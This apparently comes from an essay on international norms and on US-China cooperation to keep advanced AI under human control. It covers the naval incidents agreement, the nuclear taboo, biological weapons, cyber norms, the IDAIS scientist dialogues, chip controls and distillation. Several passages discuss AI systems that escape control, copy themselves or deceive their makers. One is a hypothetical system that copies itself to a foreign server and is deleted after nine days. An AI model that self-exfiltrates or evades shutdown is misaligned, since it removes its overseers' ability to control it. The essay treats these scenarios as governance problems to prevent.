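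The agreement met all six conditions fairly well. Neither navy wanted a collision to start a war, and neither had to give up a ship or a weapon. A captain could immediately see a breach, such as guns aimed at his ship. Naval officers negotiated the rules and then met almost every year to review complaints, even after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. The United States could value the agreement for protecting freedom of navigation, and the Soviet Union for treating its young ocean-going fleet as an equal. Serious incidents became less common but did not stop. In 1988 Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in Black Sea waters that the Soviet Union claimed. The two governments disagreed about the rights of warships there, which the agreement had not settled.

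### The nuclear taboo

No nuclear power has used nuclear weapons in war since 1945, although none has accepted a treaty that bans their use in all wars. The political scientist Nina Tannenwald argues that deterrence explains only part of this, because American leaders also refrained when their enemy could not retaliate in kind, as in Vietnam and in the 1991 war against Iraq. She compared their private discussions over time and found that they treated nuclear weapons less and less as an ordinary military option. She concludes that a taboo had developed that made using them seem illegitimate.

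Breaches of the nuclear taboo are extremely visible, and the danger is shared. But in 1953 John Foster Dulles, the US secretary of state, complained to colleagues that the Soviet Union had succeeded in setting atomic weapons apart from all others, a distinction he considered false and wanted to break down. The United States came to observe the taboo even though Dulles had seen it as serving a rival. This suggests that a norm doesn't have to belong to neither side, although it helps.

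It is harder to show how much the taboo itself restrained anyone. In 1967 four scientists advising the Pentagon concluded that nuclear weapons would bring no decisive military advantage in Vietnam and could leave American forces exposed if the other side obtained them too. A president who read this would have had a self-interested reason to refrain, with or without a taboo. In experiments published in 2013, Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino found that many Americans would support a nuclear strike if it worked much better than a conventional one. The public's aversion may be weaker than Tannenwald's account suggests, although leaders also answer to allies and to their own consciences.

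### Two norms that governments broke in secret

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, bans developing and stockpiling germ weapons. The Soviet Union was one of its three sponsors but then secretly expanded its own weapons programme, partly through Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise and employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people, and Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. A senior scientist who defected in 1989 told Britain about the programme, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that it had continued.

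The ban addressed a shared danger, since epidemics can cross borders, and its text left little doubt that the Soviet programme was illegal. But the convention gave nobody the right to inspect, and laboratories that make vaccines can look much like those that make weapons. Soviet leaders could therefore expect a large secret advantage (G) with little risk of discovery (p). The lies about tainted meat show that they knew they were breaking a norm. As with the torture ban, the norm survived its most powerful violator, but it did not protect the people of Sverdlovsk.

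In cyberspace, it can be obvious that a norm has been broken but unclear who broke it. In 2015 government experts from twenty countries, including the United States, Russia and China, agreed at the United Nations on eleven voluntary norms. One was that a state should not knowingly damage another's critical infrastructure "contrary to its obligations under international law". On 23 December that year the General Assembly called on all states to be guided by the experts' report. The same day, hackers cut off electricity to more than 200,000 customers in Ukraine. Almost five years later, American prosecutors charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack, and Russia denied responsibility.

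The experts failed to agree on a further report in 2017, mainly because they disagreed about how international law applies. In 2021 all UN members endorsed the eleven norms again. Governments have kept the text through years of cyberattacks, so a norm's survival on paper is weak evidence that it restrains anyone. Attackers gained advantages over their enemies and could deny what they had done.

All five norms involved some shared danger, so shared danger cannot explain why they fared differently. The norm on nuclear locks succeeded even though others could not see breaches, because governments gained nothing by cheating. Cheating on the other four gave a government at least a temporary advantage, and the two that failed most often were those whose breaches others could not see or could not trace. Five well-known cases cannot establish a rule, but they fit the inequality better than the idea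 that shared danger is enough.

### Scientists in nuclear arms control

Visibility and advantage are partly matters of opinion, which experts can change. In a 1992 article, the political scientist Emanuel Adler argued that American strategists and scientists developed the main ideas of nuclear arms control, took them into the Kennedy administration and spread them to their Soviet counterparts. One idea was that missile defences could make both sides less safe by encouraging them to build more missiles. When American officials put this to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, in 1967, he thought it absurd to object to defence, but in 1972 the Soviet Union signed a treaty that strictly limited missile defences.

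Matthew Evangelista's book *Unarmed Forces* (1999) attributes part of the change to Soviet scientists who had discussed the subject with Americans at the unofficial Pugwash conferences. Evangelista argues that political systems affect how such ideas spread. In the United States, scientists could easily find an official who would listen, but they then needed a coalition in government and Congress. In the Soviet Union, few people could reach the leader, but policy could change quickly if he was persuaded. In 1986, Soviet scientists with access to Mikhail Gorbachev arranged for American seismologists to install instruments near the main Soviet nuclear test site, which made it easier to detect a breach of a test ban.

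Besides the scientists' influence, the Soviet Union had reason to fear that the richer United States would win a race to build missile defences. Access to leaders can also harm a norm as well as help it. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist and vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, used his access to persuade the leadership that modern biology could produce new weapons, around the time the Soviet Union was joining the ban on biological weapons.

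### Talks among AI scientists

The closest equivalent of Pugwash for AI is the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). The Turing Award-winning computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao convened the first meeting in England in October 2023 with Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University, a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu. The group has since met in Beijing, Venice, Shanghai and London. Participants have included Geoffrey Hinton, the former Chinese vice foreign minister Fu Ying, an Anthropic researcher and the head of the Chinese AI company Zhipu.

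Their statements became more specific over time. In 2023 the scientists warned of "a serious risk that future AI systems may escape human control altogether", according to the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*. In Beijing in March 2024 they proposed banning the development of systems that can copy or improve themselves, seek power or deceive their makers. In Venice that September they called for emergency agreements between states and for research on how to verify safety claims. The Shanghai statement of July 2025 said that some systems were already able and inclined to undermine their creators' efforts to control them.

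The London declaration of 2026 dealt mainly with attackers. According to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026), it warned that groups with minimal technical skill would gain some of the cyberattack abilities of states within a year, and mentioned loss of control as a challenge still ahead. Rivals may find it easier to agree about attackers than about loss of control, because a criminal who uses AI against banks in both countries is more clearly a common enemy than either country's own models.

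The dialogues' effect on official texts is difficult to trace. China's expert committee wrote that AI should always be under human control in 2021, two years before the first dialogue, so the dialogues cannot have caused that sentence. The committee's work may instead have influenced the dialogues, since Xue Lan, who chaired it, later signed the statements from Beijing and Venice (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025, *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*).

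The danger that AI might copy itself is the most likely case of the scientists influencing policy. The scientists presented their proposal on self-copying systems to senior Chinese officials in March 2024, and IDAIS reports that the officials were enthusiastic. The danger then appeared in the Seoul ministers' statement in May and in the Chinese standards committee's first framework in September. Some participants also held positions from which they could have passed the idea on. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists two people from CAICT, the government research institute, among the Shanghai signatories. Less than two months after the Shanghai meeting, the Chinese framework of September 2025 made preventing loss of control a governing principle. Sheehan and Singer note that China's most influential government-adjacent technical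 organisations contributed to it.

But the idea in these texts could have come from elsewhere. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* describes how Chinese academics and journalists read foreign debates about AI and bring them into the making of regulations. Chinese leaders also have their own advisers. Zheng Nanning, who briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025, warned at a Shanghai conference that July that self-improving AI could lead to loss of control, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*. A year later Xi told the same conference that countries must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control", according to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). No public evidence connects Xi's remark to any particular scientist.

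Singer and colleagues describe how experts including Yao, Xue and Fu worked towards a Chinese counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. They regard its opening in February 2025 as a victory for people who had long warned about catastrophic risks, and as proof that such ideas can move between political systems without a treaty. But they think the Chinese government supported the body largely because it wanted a place in international discussions. At its launch, the body represented China abroad and did not test Chinese models.

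Access is weaker on the American side. IDAIS mentions meetings with senior Chinese officials in Beijing and Shanghai but none with senior American ones. Other groups have tried to fill the gap. Two weeks before Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, three American researchers travelled to China to discuss loss of control and concluded that there was a basis for structured talks (Kelly, Beall and Elmgren, *Ahead of Beijing*, 2026). The presidents then agreed to set up an official dialogue, although nobody has shown that the trip contributed. Evangelista's argument would suggest that persuading one leader achieves more in Beijing than in Washington, where scientists also need allies who will still be there after the next election.

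### The conditions applied to human control

The table judges how well each object of human control met the conditions in late 2026.

| Condition | Weapons | Nuclear launch | Decisions about people | Highly capable AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared danger | Partly, through accidents and escalation | Yes | Hardly, since most harm stays at home | Yes, if a system escapes or spreads |
| Little advantage lost | No, where drones must work without a radio link | Yes, unless leaders come to want faster retaliation | Yes | Only if testing causes short delays |
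| Visible breaches | Seldom | No | Often, through complaints and courts | Seldom, since most happen inside companies |
| Experts with access | Diplomats and officers meet regularly | Few official talks | Yes, but rivals need them less | Scientists talk, with better access in Beijing |
| Belongs to neither rival | Yes, to campaigners and smaller states | Partly, since the US, Britain and France began it | Yes | Increasingly doubtful |
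| Own reasons possible | Yes, but the duty is vague | Yes, and the duty is fairly clear | Yes | Yes, but the duty is mostly missing |

Human oversight of automated decisions scores well mainly because rivalry hardly affects it. A Chinese office that reviews benefit claims properly does not give the United States an advantage. The norm for nuclear launch resembles the early locks, since it is hard to verify but states give up little by keeping it. It would be in danger if generals became convinced that only a machine could respond in time. The norm for weapons has wide support and a respectable origin, but following it puts armies at a disadvantage in battle.

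Highly capable AI poses the clearest shared danger, but germ weapons posed one too. A developer could lose its lead by running a long safety test, and most of its violations would happen on its own computers, so better means of verification would help most. Bucknall and colleagues think verification research and shared protocols are among the safest subjects for rivals to work on together, because they give away relatively little. The incident channel of September 2026 is a more modest step. While the two governments were still discussing it, Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, reported a proposal for it to cover incidents that threaten national security. Self-reporting makes failures visible, but a government can leave out the embarrassing ones.

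The two governments may also lack people who could act on what the experts tell them. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026) argues that neither has an institution with both the technical ability to evaluate models and authority over national security. By contrast, the admirals who negotiated with each other in 1972 could also give orders to the ships.

A growing problem is that the norm can become associated with one rival. Jiemian's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026), from the July conference in China, includes a promise to "ensure that AI always remains under human control". Basu points out that the diplomatic part of the American AI Action Plan is mostly about countering Chinese influence in international bodies. An American official who follows the plan could come to oppose the phrase because China uses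 it so often. Countries that deal with both rivals could keep the phrase neutral. For example, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists assessing the risk of loss of control among the subjects for joint scientific work.

### The realist objection

Realists in international relations hold that norms last only while they suit the interests of powerful states. On this view, states support human control because they do not yet gain by giving it up. Once an autonomous weapon wins a war, or self-improving AI seems likely to give one state a decisive lead, they expect governments to abandon the norm or reinterpret it to permit what they want. The states that refuse binding rules on autonomous weapons are mostly those that build them. Half of the six conditions also describe interests, which seems to support the realist view.

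A selfish government may still follow a safety norm if it expects its rivals to follow it too. Suppose two governments each choose between testing their most powerful models thoroughly and rushing them out. If both test, each gets a benefit of 10. A government that tests while its rival rushes gets 0, and a government that rushes gets 6 whatever its rival does. Testing is then the better choice for a government that thinks its rival is more than 60 per cent likely to test, because 0.6 × 10 = 6. If each thinks the other is only 50 per cent likely to test, both will rush and get 6, although both would have got 10 if they had tested.

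Between rivals, a norm can matter even if neither side becomes less selfish, because it changes what each side expects. *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) recommends talks for much the same reason. Sheehan assumes that each government will act in its own interest and that neither will trust the other's promises. But officials who discuss a danger in detail can usually tell whether the other side has thought seriously about it, and without information both sides will assume the worst. Sheehan calls this approach "AI safety in parallel", since each country would improve its own safety without a binding agreement.

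A realist can answer by raising the payoff for rushing while the rival tests. If that payoff is 12, a government does better by rushing whatever it expects its rival to do, and information alone no longer helps. To choose testing, it would also need to fear being caught rushing. So the disagreement is partly about how large a lead a government could gain by skipping safety work, which nobody knows. The lead may also differ between skipping a two-week shutdown test and skipping a year's pause.

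A second reply is that a norm can make a breach more politically damaging. The presidents Tannenwald studied had to consider how allies and voters would react to a nuclear strike, and those reactions depended partly on the taboo. Realists may say that avoiding such reactions is also an interest, but if anything a government wants counts as an interest, realism can explain every outcome afterward without predicting any. The objection is most useful when realists specify the interest beforehand. They can do this for germ weapons, where they would have expected cheating because it offered a secret advantage at low risk. No government is publicly known to have had to choose between keeping humans in control of AI and gaining a large lead in it, so the objection remains untested for this norm.

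### Chip controls and copied models

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. It also accuses Chinese companies of copying American models by training on the models' answers, a method called distillation. In September 2026 three American security agencies named six of these companies, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). The official texts mostly show no sign that such disputes directly destroy safety norms. China signed the Bletchley declaration two weeks after Washington tightened its chip controls in October 2023, and the two governments discussed their incident channel less than two weeks after the accusations of September 2026.

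The disputes do more damage to the contacts that could put a text into practice. In the 1990s, American and Chinese nuclear laboratories exchanged methods for protecting nuclear material. The programme ended after a US congressional committee accused China of stealing weapon designs, although better protection of Chinese nuclear material would have made Americans safer too. *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026) traces the wider history of these contacts to the political opening of the early 1970s. The two countries opened a joint nuclear security centre near Beijing in 2016, but NTI (2026) reports that strategic competition has since derailed official cooperation on nuclear security. Experts still meet at the centre unofficially.

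A company that wants to stop rivals from training on its model's reasoning has a good excuse for showing outsiders less of it, even though that reasoning may contain the first signs that the model is evading control. Copying a model this way, known as distillation, can also pass on its abilities without the safeguards around the original. Both effects make it harder to see who is keeping AI under human control, though neither makes anyone reject the principle.

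The effects of chip controls are less certain. They may slow the development of dangerous models in China, but they may also encourage Chinese companies to spend their scarce chips on performance rather than safety tests. In DigiChina's *Forum*, the analyst Xiaomeng Lu writes that Chinese decision-makers treated the safety of the underlying models as a distant problem when those models lagged, and became more attentive to it as the models approached the frontier. If Lu is right, keeping China behind makes its models less dangerous but also makes its government less concerned about their safety.

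China might also offer to do more on safety in return for chips. Sheehan argues that the United States should refuse such an offer, because safety work done as a half-hearted concession will not succeed. The history of the locks supports this, since the Soviet Union needed nothing in return for controlling its own weapons. A government that makes a promise in return for chips also has an excuse to break it if the chips stop coming.

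Rivalry also makes the evidence harder to interpret. Rebecca Arcesati, another contributor to DigiChina's *Forum*, discusses reports that Beijing may restrict access to Chinese open models and says it is unclear whether officials are worried about safety or technology leaks. American restrictions on powerful models raise the same question. A researcher who counted all these restrictions as safety measures could mistake two governments' efforts to protect their technology for the spread of a safety norm.

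### When useful vagueness becomes emptiness

Diplomats often choose vague words so that governments can sign the same text. Chen and Gao, drawing on the political scientist Carla Winston, divide a norm into a problem, a value and a behaviour, which helps to show that vagueness about the behaviour does more harm than vagueness about the value. The American and Soviet navies valued their agreement for different reasons, but this did little harm because both knew what it meant not to aim a gun.

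Vagueness about the behaviour a norm covers is more dangerous. Suppose China and the United States have each promised that AI will always remain under human control. An AI system then copies itself from a company's computers to a server abroad, and the company notices after nine days, deletes the copy and resumes work. A safety researcher would say that the company's government broke its promise for those nine days. Chinese officials could answer that they had licensed the company and could have closed it at any time. This answer could even be sincere, since "control" has several meanings in Chinese policy. American officials could answer that the company had followed its own voluntary policy. Each government could accuse the other and excuse itself on the same facts, so the promise would have no force in this case.

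Under a stricter version of Jurkovich's test, a norm passes if both sides can name in advance at least one act that each would call a breach even if it committed the act itself. The 2024 statement by Biden and Xi on nuclear weapons passes, because letting a machine decide by itself to launch would clearly break it. The sentence Xi used in Shenzhen fails. The 2015 cyber norm on infrastructure is borderline. Shutting down a hospital's power in peacetime looks like a breach, but a government can dispute whether it was "contrary to its obligations under international law".

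A norm can pass the test and still be ineffective, as the Soviet germ weapons showed. A norm that fails the test can be made clearer later. The navies did not set a minimum distance between ships in 1972, but their officers met regularly to discuss what had gone wrong, so a vague duty to keep clear became more definite. The cyber experts also added explanations to their norms in 2021. Vague wording is useful as long as somebody has the job of making it more precise. If a government repeats the same words for years and blocks every attempt to apply them to a case, it is probably using them to prevent a norm.

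Companies have already shown that a short promise can be specific enough for outsiders to check. At the Seoul summit in 2024, sixteen of them, including China's Zhipu, promised that before the Paris summit they would publish plans for managing severe risks. According to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), an independent tracker found after the deadline that six had fully met the commitments, four had partly met them and six had fallen short. Outsiders could name the companies that had broken the promise, even though it was not legally binding and did not explain why severe risks matter.

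Governments could do the same for loss of control. They might agree, for example, that if a model evades an attempt to stop it, its developer may not run it again until people outside the company have tested a way to stop it. Beijing could accept this rule to protect the party's authority, and Washington to protect national security. Neither would have to endorse the other's reasons or share details of the model. But each would have to delay one of its own companies in the middle of a race, so the rule would be much harder to agree on than the sentence about control.
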